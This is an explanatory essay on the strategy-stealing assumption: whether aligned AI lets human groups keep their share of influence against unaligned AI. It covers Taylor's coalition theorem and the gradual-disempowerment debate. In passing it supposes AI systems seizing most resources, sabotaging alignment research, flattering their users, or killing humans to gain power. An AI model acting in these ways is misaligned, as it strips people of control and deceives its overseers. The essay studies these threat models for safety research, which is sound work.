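# The strategy-stealing assumption: whether aligned AI preserves each group's share of influence

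## What the assumption says, and the terms it uses

The strategy-stealing assumption is a claim about how groups compete for long-run influence in a world with powerful artificial intelligence. Paul Christiano (2019) introduced it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* with an example in which unaligned AI, meaning AI systems with goals that humans do not share, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that about 99% of the resources civilisation ever reaches, including distant stars, would then go to things humans like. Christiano asked what would have to be true for that hope to be reasonable.

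The reasoning starts by dividing the humans into 99 groups, each holding 1% of the resources. With the AI, that makes a hundred parties of equal size. If every human group can acquire influence as effectively as the AI can, each party should expect 1% of the final total, so the human groups together should expect 99%.

"Expect" here has its statistical sense. An expected share of 99% could mean that humans hold exactly 99% of influence forever, or that they have a 99% chance of holding all influence and a 1% chance of holding none. Most people would not regard the two as equally good.

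### The wording of the claim

The argument depends on each human group being able to do as well as the AI, a condition Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win it a similar amount of flexible influence. The same claim can also apply to two countries or two families. In its general form, the assumption is that a group can match whatever an equally large actor can do to gain long-run influence.

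Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. Money is the clearest example, but land and computing power also count. Flexibility matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips can start turning steel into paperclips today, but a human group would gain nothing by doing the same. The group needs a version of the plan that lets it keep the steel. When commenters questioned him, Christiano described the assumption in similar terms, saying that good plans for having a long-term impact translate into plans for acquiring flexible influence.

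"Similarly sized" refers to resources, so a thousand rich people may count as a larger group than a million poor ones. The condition is needed because some strategies work better for bigger groups. For example, someone who prefers to trade with people who share their values will find more partners if those values are common. A majority can therefore copy a minority's strategy, but the reverse is not always possible.

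A group's share is its flexible influence divided by the total that everyone holds. Market prices make money, land and computing power roughly comparable, but a permanent seat on the UN Security Council has no market price, so any figure for a share is best read as a quantity in a model.

The assumption is only that a matching strategy exists, not that anyone will use it or that keeping influence will lead to a good outcome. Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's post, noticed that people, including Christiano, were switching between this narrow claim about influence and a stronger claim that things also turn out well. The assumption is also about keeping a share of influence, not getting one. Rohin Shah, another commenter, agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting one another would probably keep at least 99%, but was puzzled about how the world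 would reach that starting point. Shah usually worried about scenarios in which people deploy unaligned systems and those systems take the majority of resources.

### Why the argument needs intent alignment

A human group can match an AI's strategy only if it has capable AI working on its behalf. In an earlier post, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property, usually called intent alignment, concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples, mistakenly thinking the operator prefers them to oranges, still counts as aligned because the assistant was trying to get what the operator wanted. Christiano conceded that the definition is very imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" or "wanting" means for a machine.

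The dependence is easiest to see when alignment fails completely. "Build a really smart AI" may be the most powerful strategy available to anyone. If every such system inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, the strategy would serve only people who want paperclips, and nobody else would benefit from copying it. Christiano considers this the most important way the assumption is likely to fail. Partial failure also matters, because developers may find that they can align a system only by making it slower or less capable, a loss called the alignment tax. Groups that accept this loss can still imitate their rivals, but less effectively.

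Intent alignment is not quite enough for the argument, because its definition leaves out ability, and a system can try hard on its user's behalf but plan badly. The aligned system must also plan about as well as the unaligned one, which Christiano thinks a proper solution to alignment would ensure. He imagines an aligned AI using whatever procedure a rival used to find its moves, rather than watching the rival and copying them. Even if the aligned AI understood nothing about its user, it could still look for a plan that is useful for a wide variety of long-term goals.

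Wei Dai doubted that this could work while the user stays in charge of long-term planning, because the user might fail to see that some resource is valuable. Christiano answered that a user who expects rivals' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather those instead, and that an aligned AI would do so. Wei Dai replied that a person playing chess against a superhuman program may know that the opponent is getting into better positions and still have no remedy except to hand every move to a program that plays directly to win. The example does not refute the assumption, but it suggests that a user might have to delegate nearly all the planning to keep pace, and then trust that the influence will still be there to use at the end.

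### Where the name comes from

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games and is misleading, because nobody steals anything. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) traces the method to John Nash's argument about the game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns colouring hexagons on a symmetric board. Red tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and Blue tries to connect the left edge to the right. Once the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded.

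Suppose the player who moves second in Hex had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could then colour any hexagon and follow the same strategy, pretending to be the second player. An extra hexagon of one's own colour can only help in Hex, so the first player would also be certain to win. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy. Because Hex has no draws, the first player must have one.

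The proof shows that a winning strategy exists, but not what it is. Bodwin and Grossman proved that for two broad classes of games that admit such proofs, one of which includes Hex, finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. The gap between knowing that a good strategy exists and knowing what it is also arises with AI, which is why so much of the argument between Christiano and Wei Dai concerned how an aligned system would find its plans.

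Little else from the Hex proof carries over. The proof needs two players who alternate turns and see the whole board, and a game in which an extra move never hurts. Chess fails the last condition, because in some positions a player would rather pass. Competition among states, companies and AI systems fails nearly all of them. Many parties act at once, often in secret, and the outcome is a division of influence rather than a single winner. The contradiction the proof relies on also disappears. With three or more parties, two can combine against a third even under rules that treat all of them alike, so symmetry alone does not protect anyone. For mathematical support, Christiano turned to Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which proved that in symmetric games where the players divide a fixed total of one, a large majority that knows its rivals' policies can secure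 a share roughly in proportion to its size.

### Shares and growth rates

A small formula shows what the assumption has to deliver. Let group i start with share s_i, and let its flexible influence grow at a constant rate g_i per year. Its share after t years is its own holdings divided by everyone's:

share of group i at time t = s_i e^(g_i t) / Σ_j s_j e^(g_j t)

The sum in the denominator runs over all groups, including group i.

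If two groups start with equal holdings and grow at 2% and 3% a year, compounded continuously, then after a century the first has multiplied its holdings by e², or about 7.4, and the second by e³, or about 20.1. The slower group's share has fallen from 50% to 7.4 / (7.4 + 20.1), or about 27%, even though it is more than seven times as rich as when it began. Because share and absolute welfare can move in opposite directions, a claim about one doesn't establish how the other has changed.

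The change in the ratio between two groups depends only on the difference between their growth rates. If both grew ten points faster, the split after a century would be the same. In Christiano's opening case, an AI that starts with 1% and grows one point a year faster than the humans would take about 460 years to reach half of the total, or about 46 years with a ten-point advantage.

A one-time loss lowers a group's share once, whereas a permanent gap in growth rates, however small, eventually takes the slower group's share towards zero. Suppose the humans lose half of everything they own on the first day, and from then on both sides grow at the same rate. The human share drops from 99% to about 98% and stays there. Real growth rates change over time, so the shares depend on the total growth each group has accumulated. A version of the assumption can therefore allow one-time setbacks and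 still be worth having, but it must imply that growth rates are equal, or at least that any gaps close before they do much damage.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned blog essay, reaches the same conclusion by considering how humanity could lose its power, meaning flexible influence. Humanity now holds all of this power. For AI systems to end up with all of it, people must first give some away irreversibly, and the AI systems' share must then outgrow what people kept. If humanity can increase its power as fast as the AI systems increase theirs, it loses some power through the first mistake but does not go on to lose the rest.

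### Gradual disempowerment

The assumption has become more important since researchers began to describe ways humans could lose control without an AI takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. It argues that these systems have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without people. For example, a state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has much more reason to listen to them than one funded by taxes on AI profits. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. It argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to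 prevent either.

If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, that last claim is harder to defend. Everyone who owns something today could have it managed by an aligned AI that competes as well as any rival, so it is hard to see how all of those owners would lose their shares. Ryan Greenblatt made roughly this objection in a forum discussion of the paper. He granted that there are arguments against the assumption, but thought none of them looked existential once everyone has highly capable, aligned AI representatives and people are physically safe from weapons such as engineered pathogens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, reaches the related conclusion that the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few human hands. The assumption does not rule out the second outcome, which would still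 be bad for most people. Existing shares are unequal, and someone whose only asset is the ability to work may have very little flexible influence to preserve.

One of the paper's authors agreed in the same discussion that Greenblatt's objection was good, but replied that races to the bottom might still be hard to avoid. Things may go well if avoiding them requires little sacrifice, but if it requires a lot, people could enter such races knowingly. This reply concerns the ability of all groups together to choose among overall outcomes, which can be called collective direction. The assumption covers only how influence is divided among groups, which is a separate matter. Every group could keep its present share while competition pushes them all towards an outcome that none would have chosen.

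Christiano's post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, beginning with alignment itself. He set aside one of them, the possibility that important effects of our choices come through simulations of civilisations like ours, and judged the assumption not really true but a good enough approximation to act on. In a poll on the forum page where the post appeared, 18 of the 23 readers who gave a probability for that judgment put it below 50%. The median was 28%, and answers ranged from 5% to 75%.

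## The theorem about majority coalitions

Jessica Taylor's theorem is about a simple kind of game, which makes it possible to see exactly what the argument from copying needs. A number of players, n, divide a total of one among themselves. Each chooses an action from the same menu, and the shares depend on everyone's choices and on an unknown fact about the world, x. In symbols, player i receives s_i(x, a_1, …, a_n), where a_1 to a_n are the players' actions, and

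s_i ≥ 0 for every player, and s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n = 1

The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Each player can stand for an equal slice of the world's resources, so a group with 90% of those resources is a coalition of 90 players out of 100.

A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over the joint actions of its members. Members can coordinate, for example by all acting on the same die roll, but separate coalitions randomise independently.

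Taylor's earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, gives an example of x. The sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and people must buy solar panels that absorb one colour or the other. If 60% of all panels bought absorb green, an AI that doesn't know its user's forecast can copy that mix by spending 60% of the user's panel budget on green panels and 40% on blue. The user then produces the same percentage of all energy under either sun, though an AI with a good forecast could do better.

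### A large majority can keep its share

Taylor's main result, Theorem 2, applies this idea to coalitions. Let k be a whole number greater than 1. If a coalition contains at least (k−1)/k of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game, then for any policies the other players have adopted, the coalition has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k−1)/k, whatever x turns out to be.

To prove this, we treat everyone outside the coalition as one opposing group of m players. The coalition has at least k−1 times as many members, so it can form k−1 groups of m players each, and any players left over can do anything. Each group draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the opponents, independently of the other groups.

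There are now k groups of m players, all behaving in statistically the same way. Swapping the opponents with any one of the copying groups would not change the pattern of play, so by symmetry every group has the same expected share, r. The k groups together have an expected share of kr, the leftover players have an expected share of at least zero, and all the shares add up to 1, so kr is at most 1. The opponents' expected share is therefore at most 1/k, and the coalition's is at least 1 − 1/k. The swap does not change x, so the argument holds for each possible x separately, and the coalition doesn't need to know the true x.

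With 100 players, a coalition of 90 faces 10 opponents and can split into nine groups of ten. Together with the opponents, that makes ten equal groups, each expecting 10%, so the coalition secures 90%. A coalition of 70 faces 30 opponents and can form only two groups of 30, with ten players left over. The opponents are one of three equal groups and might get a third, so the coalition is guaranteed two thirds.

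| Coalition | Opponents | Copying groups | Players left over | Guaranteed expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 99% |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 75 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 70 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 66.7% |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 51 | 49 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The guarantee rises in steps because the proof can use only whole copies of the opposing group. A coalition just short of two thirds is guaranteed only half, a shortfall of almost 17 percentage points. For coalitions of 90% or more, the shortfall is less than one point. Christiano's example, with 99% on one side and 1% on the other, has no shortfall.

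### Minorities have no such guarantee

A majority can sometimes do better than copy. Taylor proves in Theorem 1 that, for any number of players, there are symmetric unit-sum games in which any coalition of more than half the players can take a share as close to the whole payoff as one likes.

The proof constructs such a game. Everyone picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and the players who picked the most popular number split the prize equally. A coalition of 51 out of 100 players secretly chooses one number at random, and all 51 pick it. Their number is certain to be the most popular, and each outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it, so the 49 outsiders together expect less than 0.1% of the prize. A larger range of numbers would reduce that further.

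The rules treat all 100 players alike, and the outsiders know the majority's plan, but copying it doesn't help them because 49 players can't make their own number win. So no strategy can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share in every symmetric game. The theorem protects Christiano's 99 human groups together against the AI, but it doesn't protect any one group, which is a minority of 1%, against an alliance of the others.

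Some games do protect minorities. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 10 and receives that number divided by the sum of everyone's numbers. A player who picks 10 gets at least 1/n, even if all the others conspire. *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) gives an exact test for whether a game offers this protection. The test is for zero-sum games, in which gains and losses cancel out, but subtracting 1/n from every share turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum one. A player using strategy s is sure to avoid a loss against all the others united exactly when "everyone plays s" is an equilibrium that no group could profit by leaving together. The game with the sum passes this test. In the game with the most popular number, a majority can always profit by leaving together, so no player can guarantee a 1/n share alone. How safe a small group would be in real competition depends on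 how much others gain by combining against it.

Taylor doubted that a large coalition could keep such a secret, because a small coalition would find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. If the 49 outsiders learned the number, they would pick it too, and all 100 players would get equal shares. The strategy in Theorem 2 avoids this problem because its copying groups are no larger than the opposing group, and each needs to coordinate only internally, as the opponents already do.

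### Why a majority can lose ground

No better proof can close the gap for the coalition of 70, even though that coalition could copy its opponents twice and still have ten players left over. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, showed this using a small game that a reader had suggested.

Five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more common colour each pay 1, and the others divide the money equally. If everyone chooses the same colour, no one pays. Two players form a team, and one chooses red while the other chooses blue. The other three also form a team and may look at the pair's choices before making their own.

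The pair has one player on each colour. If the team of three all choose blue, the four blue players pay 1 each and the one red player, who belongs to the pair, collects 4. The pair gains 3 overall and the team loses 3. The team does better by splitting, with two on blue and one on red. The three blue players then pay 1 each and the two red players receive 1.5 each, so the pair gains 0.5 and the team loses 0.5. Exchanging the colours gives the same results, so the team of three loses whatever it chooses.

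Adding 1 to every player's result and dividing by 5 turns this into a unit-sum game. The team of three, which is 60% of the players, can then get at most (3 − 0.5)/5, or half of the total. Theorem 2 guarantees a coalition of 60% at least 50%, so no stronger guarantee could be true.

Armstrong extended the game to coalitions of other sizes by using as many colours as the minority has players. Each member of the minority picks a different colour, and the players with the least common colours win. With 100 players and a minority of 30, the minority gets a third of the total even when the other 70 play as well as possible. The minority's share always equals the maximum that Theorem 2 allows, so the steps in the table are a property of symmetric games, and a better proof could not remove them.

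The team of three is at a disadvantage because it has an odd number of players, not because it is a majority. Two of its players can copy the pair perfectly by choosing one colour each, but the third has no partner, and whichever colour this player chooses becomes the more common one. In a seven-player version, a team of four can form two such pairs, and it beats a team of three.

The leftover player also shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee each member of a coalition a share. If two of the three copy the pair and keep their winnings, each pair ends up with half the total and the fifth player gets nothing. The coalition still has the total that Theorem 2 guarantees. In the same way, humanity could keep its total share while some people lost all of theirs.

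### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 2 needs symmetry, knowledge of the opponents' policies, a fixed total, and actions that mean the same thing whoever takes them.

Symmetry is hard even to write down correctly. Taylor's formula says that for every permutation p, or reordering, of the players,

s_i(x, a_1, …, a_n) = s_p(i)(x, a_p(1), …, a_p(n))

Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, proved that with three or more players this condition forces everyone to receive the same payoff, whatever they do. In a unit-sum game, all shares would then always be 1/n and there would be nothing to prove. Suppose that only player 1 chooses action b, and that p sends player 1 to 2, player 2 to 3 and player 3 to 1. The formula then equates player 1's share with the share player 2 would get if only player 3 chose b, so it compares a player who chose b with one who didn't. The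 correct condition has player p(i) take the action that player i took. The error doesn't affect Theorem 2, because its proof only swaps groups, and the two conditions agree for swaps.

Real competition may not be symmetric. Large owners may earn higher returns than small ones, and a group that can threaten destruction may have an option that others would never use. The model also has the coalition copy its opponents' policy without delay.

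The coalition has to know its opponents' policy, although not the particular actions they will draw from it. If x were known and the set of possible actions were finite, the coalition wouldn't need to know the policy, because von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that one policy would secure the same share against every opponent. But the knowledge matters when x is unknown. Suppose ten players, nine of them allies, must each buy green or blue solar panels. The players whose panels suit the sun divide all the energy equally, or all ten do if nobody's panels suit it. If the allies know that the tenth player is buying green, they can all buy green and be sure of 90%, even if the tenth player knows more about the sun than they do. If they don't know what the tenth player is buying, they might buy five green and four blue. They would then get only 83% if the tenth player correctly chose green,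 or 80% if the tenth player correctly chose blue.

Because the total is fixed, a group that keeps its share also keeps its amount. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's post, traces several of the eleven failures to real totals not being fixed. For example, one group might threaten to destroy value or want others to have less. Small groups also have less reason to contribute to things that benefit everyone, such as precautions against extinction, and they can gain share by leaving larger groups to provide them.

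To illustrate this last problem, suppose ten groups hold 10 units each, and any group can spend 1 unit on a project that gives every group 0.3 units. If nine groups contribute and one doesn't, the nine end with 11.7 units each and the tenth with 12.7, so the tenth's share rises from 10% to about 10.8%. The nine could copy it by refusing to contribute too. That would still protect their share, restoring it to the full 90%, but it would leave them worse off, with 10 units each instead of 11.7.

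Taylor doubted the last condition, that an action means the same thing for everyone. In the real world, the best way for a person or group to gain resources depends on facts about them, such as their location. If a mining company finds ore under its own land, a rival can't profit by digging in the same spot.

Another game from the discussion of Armstrong's result has the same difficulty. Five people each name a partner, and anyone who isn't part of a mutual pair pays a dollar to everyone else. The game is not symmetric in Taylor's sense, although it seems perfectly fair. If player 1 succeeds by naming player 2, player 3 gains nothing by naming player 2 as well. Player 3 has to copy a more general strategy, such as "name your ally".

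Taylor suggested treating each action in the model as a method for turning one's own situation into a strategy for gaining resources. The mining company's action would then be its method for finding ore. But Taylor didn't see how to interpret a rival's behaviour as such a method so that others could copy it, and left the question for further work. This is a serious gap for the strategy-stealing assumption, since nearly every real strategy depends on its user's situation.

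### Two ways to fail at copying

An example from finance in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* shows what can go wrong in practice. A hedge fund has a million dollars and accidentally gives $100,000 of it to a competitor. If the competitor then earns higher returns, its share of the total will keep growing. To prevent this, the fund can divide its remaining $900,000 among nine smaller funds and have each follow the competitor's strategy. All ten should then expect the same return, and the original owner keeps 90% of the money.

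The plan fails if the nine funds don't know what the competitor is doing, and investment firms try to hide their methods. It can also fail if the funds know the method but can't copy it. For example, the competitor might make its money by training a machine learning model on historical prices, and the nine funds might have no engineers who could build one. Taylor's model excludes both problems, because in it the coalition knows its opponents' policy and every player can take every action.

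The two problems are related because how much a fund needs to know depends on how capable it is. A fund without engineers learns nothing useful from hearing that its competitor trains a model, but it could run the same system if it had the source code and the data. A very capable fund might need to know only that the aim is to make money, since it could find an equally good method itself. This suggests two remedies for AI. People can study the systems they compete with until they understand those systems' strategies well enough to use them. The essay gives this as one purpose of interpretability research, the study of how AI systems work internally. People can also rely, as Christiano does, on aligned systems that plan as well as their rivals.

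Neither remedy helps when a plan is useless to whoever copies it. For example, an AI system might gain power by killing all humans, but no human group could. The essay's answer, like Christiano's, is to copy how the rival finds its plans, which is close to Taylor's idea of copying a method instead of a move. Such copying may well be possible, but the proof of Theorem 2 does not cover it. The proof requires the copying groups to receive the same expected share as their opponents, and two equally good planners in different positions may not find equally good plans.

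## The view that aligned AI keeps each group's share roughly stable

Taylor's theorem does not show that real groups can copy one another, and Christiano concedes that there is no clean argument that they can. He treats strategy-stealing as a plausible default and invites people to look for ways it could fail. In its favor, he argues that the long-run future depends, roughly, on which outcomes are possible and how much weight each set of preferences has in choosing among them. He thinks people today can do little to change the range of possible outcomes, because it depends mostly on the resources of distant stars. Apart from causing extinction, they therefore affect the long-run future mainly by shifting the weights. This argument assumes that groups will eventually find the deals that benefit all of them, which Christiano expects but does not consider obvious.

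Today a preference matters mainly because someone who holds it controls resources, and gathering resources is the easiest kind of plan to copy. An aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does but put the money in a different bank account. Other plans are harder to copy. In a parliament with obscure rules, for example, some manoeuvres might help only one set of values. Opponents would then need the option of setting up a different parliament, and Christiano was unsure whether even that would be enough. But a majority can also stop a minority, even if it can't copy the minority's plan.

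Aligned AI can preserve users' shares only if they ask it for control as well as income. In the comments on his post, Christiano gave the example of a user who wants to make money through a company and then "remain in control of that company and its profits". He worried that some people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. They would lose their share even if everyone knew how to align AI.

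### Why owners and officials might keep control

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to think powerful people would not make this mistake. In the 2025 forum discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper, he argued that once people have solved alignment, selfishness alone will keep some humans in control. By solving alignment, he meant that a person can have a capable AI that serves their interests.

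Suppose a company's board is considering letting an AI run the company. The directors and shareholders can each ask their own AI how this would affect them, and they will vote against it if they learn that they would lose control. Officials can protect their positions in the same way. Greenblatt thought that people in power would almost never put an AI in charge that served their organisation's mission instead of them. If a few organisations did so and their AI systems took everything those organisations held, the systems would still have only part of the world's resources.

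Greenblatt argued that owners could let an aligned AI decide everything, because what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits. This was a reply to a commenter who defended the paper and objected that an organisation could not wait for human deliberation when its rivals could simulate a whole meeting in seconds.

The argument also does not require people to cooperate. Greenblatt granted that if everyone sought power, the side effects could in principle leave all humans with almost nothing, but he had not seen a plausible account of how this would happen. Corruption and waste mostly move power from some people to others, and they would change his conclusion only if they used up a large part of everything humans own.

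One of the paper's authors thought Greenblatt overestimated how much control leaders have even now. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they nominally direct, and an AI system might also be aligned to the institution rather than to its leader. This objection seems stronger for governments, which nobody owns, than for companies with a controlling shareholder.

### Two teams in a race

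The commenter who had raised the problem of speed then proposed a model. Teams A and B each consist of humans and AI, with the humans in charge at first. Each team decides whether its humans should stay in charge for the next week, and only the team that is stronger at the end of the week survives. A's humans tell their AI to maximise the team's power. B's humans ask for the same, provided they are certain to stay in charge. The commenter predicted that A would survive but its humans would no longer be in charge.

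Greenblatt thought this kind of model was reasonable but wanted to change some details. He asked why both teams couldn't survive, and preferred to measure how much power B loses relative to A and whether the loss continues. In his version, the teams are two AI companies, and governments and everyone else do nothing. The people at A want power to go to AI systems descended from their own, while the people at B want as many resources as possible, in expectation, for themselves. B's lead is random, so that a small head start does not decide everything. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead.

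If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does, while letting the humans decide how the resources are used in the long run. The only extra requirement is keeping those humans alive, which Greenblatt considered a negligible burden. B is therefore at almost no disadvantage, and even if the winner takes everything, B has almost a 50% chance of winning.

If alignment is not solved, B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt guessed that a month of extra safety work might give B a 50% chance of success. He counted it as success if B's AI systems were at least trying to preserve human power and to improve their own alignment. After a month's delay, B is still ahead only if it started more than a month ahead, which covers two of the six months in the range. If the winner takes everything,

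chance that B's humans win = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

This is a third of their chance with alignment solved. The delay alone reduces it from 1/2 to 1/3, and the risk that the safety work fails halves what is left. On these numbers, B does better by accepting the delay than by racing only if its chance of having aligned AI without the extra month is below one third.

The figures are rough guesses, and Greenblatt noted that much of B's chance would come from hurriedly trusting AI systems of doubtful reliability. He also thought "gradual disempowerment" was the wrong name for this failure. B's people lose because they failed to align their AI and A's people did not care about keeping control. If A's people did care, the two companies could in principle agree to slow down, but they might not manage it.

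### A one-time or a permanent cost

Greenblatt suspected that the real disagreement was over the alignment tax. He expected B to incur it roughly once, and thought the other commenter expected B to keep incurring it forever.

Permanently slower growth reduces a team's share far more than a single delay does. Suppose A and B both survive, start with equal power and double it every year. A single one-month delay lowers B's share from 50% to about 48.6%, where it stays. If staying aligned instead makes B grow 10% more slowly forever, B doubles its power nine times for every ten times A does. B's share then falls to a third after ten years and about 3% after fifty.

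The case for a one-time cost is that aligned AI can help align its successors. Tom Davidson developed this idea in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his 2025 response to the paper. He imagined millions of superintelligent AI systems working on alignment for years, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. If they are aligned well enough to make progress, each generation should be better aligned than the last. If they sabotage the work, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson therefore doubted that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, though he allowed that it might if the systems neither resisted the research nor cared about helping.

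The other commenter expected the disadvantage to continue because people would still need to check each new system. Even if an AI is perfectly aligned, trusting it without good evidence is reckless, and good evidence may take a lot of work to get. People who skip the checks will move faster. An aligned AI might also tell its user that it can build a successor that would win the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the user might accept. If a user took ten such gambles in a row and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35%.

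When Davidson tried to make the best case for the paper, he included the possibility of a permanent alignment tax. Alignment might become harder as AI systems grow more intelligent and their work more complex. In the worst case, people could compete only by using AI that diverted more than 99% of what it produced to its own ends. Nobody yet knows how the alignment tax will change from one generation of AI to the next.

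Keeping humans alive could be another permanent cost. A different commenter pointed out that the land and energy one person needs might instead support AI doing much more economically valuable work. Greenblatt answered that feeding everyone costs about 1% of world GDP today and would cost a smaller fraction of a larger economy. The commenter replied that feeding people is a minimal standard, and that letting them live as comfortably as they do now would cost closer to 100% of today's GDP.

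The same commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on labour. One pays a human $5,000 and spends the other $5,000 running five automated workers, while the other company runs ten automated workers. The commenter argued that investors would choose the second company and the first would go bankrupt. Greenblatt did not dispute that humans might soon be out of work, but he was arguing about ownership. A human can own the company with ten automated workers and spend a little of its profit on staying alive. The commenter then extended the comparison to countries, saying that a country that supports its citizens might fall behind one that spends everything on power.

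How much that matters depends on whether the support grows with the economy. Suppose two equal countries reinvest everything they produce, except that one first spends a fixed amount each year on its people. That amount shrinks relative to output as the country grows, so the country's share eventually stops falling. If the amount is 1% of initial output, the country ends up about 1% smaller than its rival, and if it is half of initial output, the country ends up half its rival's size. But if the country always spends 1% of its current output on its people, it grows more slowly than its rival forever and its share tends towards zero.

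David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, granted in an interview with Robert Wiblin that keeping humans alive may be very cheap. He was less sure that anyone would keep respecting the property rights of a small group of humans who no longer produced or decided anything.

### Handing decisions to aligned AI

Davidson's main reply to the paper was that humans would still own nearly everything. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, people can cheaply make more of them, and competition might push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. A commenter objected that companies also face competition, yet some earn more than their costs and grow. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, though he thought they might come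 close.

Davidson expected this wealth to protect human influence over culture as well. AI might produce most of what people read and watch, but humans would still be the paying audience. He also could not see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would all lose power if they had truthful AI advisers. These leaders would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. At worst, they could shelter in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of the resources those systems had won. Davidson thought there were coherent stories in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved, but he guessed that they were ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

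Much of this view depends on people having truthful AI and listening to it. Arguing the other side, Davidson imagined companies and governments choosing AI that flattered them, while a truth-seeking minority tried to keep its share by copying its rivals' strategies. The minority might keep its share and still hold less than 1% of the world's wealth. If everyone voted on how to use the stars, it would lose, because a minority can't copy the strategy of outvoting everyone else. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely.

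Davidson also disagreed that people lose control whenever they hand decisions to AI. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an aligned AI might handle complex problems much better and bring about more of what people want, which would increase their effective control. He thought that refusing to hand over decisions to such a system could be a grave mistake. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the paper, compared using this kind of AI to gaining prosthetic legs rather than being carried in a sedan chair. Greenblatt agreed.

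But the benefit goes to whoever the AI serves. According to one reply to Davidson, if AI systems ran the US government and served the state as an institution, officials might do little more than approve the systems' decisions. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship.

### Who would still have power

Greenblatt did not think his argument should reassure the typical person, because it implies only that some humans would keep control. Nearly everyone could still lose their job. Another commenter feared that one to three people would end up with power. Greenblatt also found it quite plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflict during a very rapid advance in AI, even apart from misalignment. He would not count that as total human disempowerment, because the survivors would still be in charge.

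*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, makes a stronger claim, as its title shows. Even so, Duvenaud, a co-author, accepted Greenblatt's point that AI systems aligned to particular people or organisations would at some point start working on the problem for them.

Most people would benefit from this only if they could get AI that served them. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposed that governments require AI developers to give outside companies deep access to their models, including the ability to train them further. Those companies could then compete to align the models to different users' interests, without the security risks of releasing the models publicly.

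## The view that some values win competitions because of what they value

In Greenblatt's model, both AI companies had the same means of seeking power once they had solved alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned that assumption in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He argued that some people will not want to do everything that winning requires, so they may fall behind even with perfectly aligned AI.

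### Labour, values and the things valued

Carlsmith distinguishes between who supplies labour, whose values direct it, and what those people value. When parents hire a guard to watch over their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Most workers today fill all three roles themselves, because they work for their own benefit.

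AI could create such a competition. Carlsmith expects human labour to become uncompetitive in nearly every job, even priest and poet, where some people think customers will always want a human. Human values could still compete if AI worked for them. A person's AI would earn money and fight off rivals, then give the person the proceeds to spend on whatever they care about. Carlsmith finds this picture strange, but he accepts it for the sake of argument to see whether a problem remains.

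Carlsmith thinks that even with no alignment tax, the goal an AI pursues can itself put it at a disadvantage. An AI whose owner forbids lying must compete without lies, however easily its developers aligned it. Carlsmith considers this the clearest way to state the worry that something could go wrong even after people solve alignment. He distinguishes it from negative-sum competition, which every participant would be glad to end.

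### Power-maximisers

Some differences in values do not affect who wins a competition. A utilitarian who wants to maximise happiness and an agent that wants to maximise paperclips should gather resources in the same way, and they differ only in what they finally build. The strategy-stealing assumption fits this case well.

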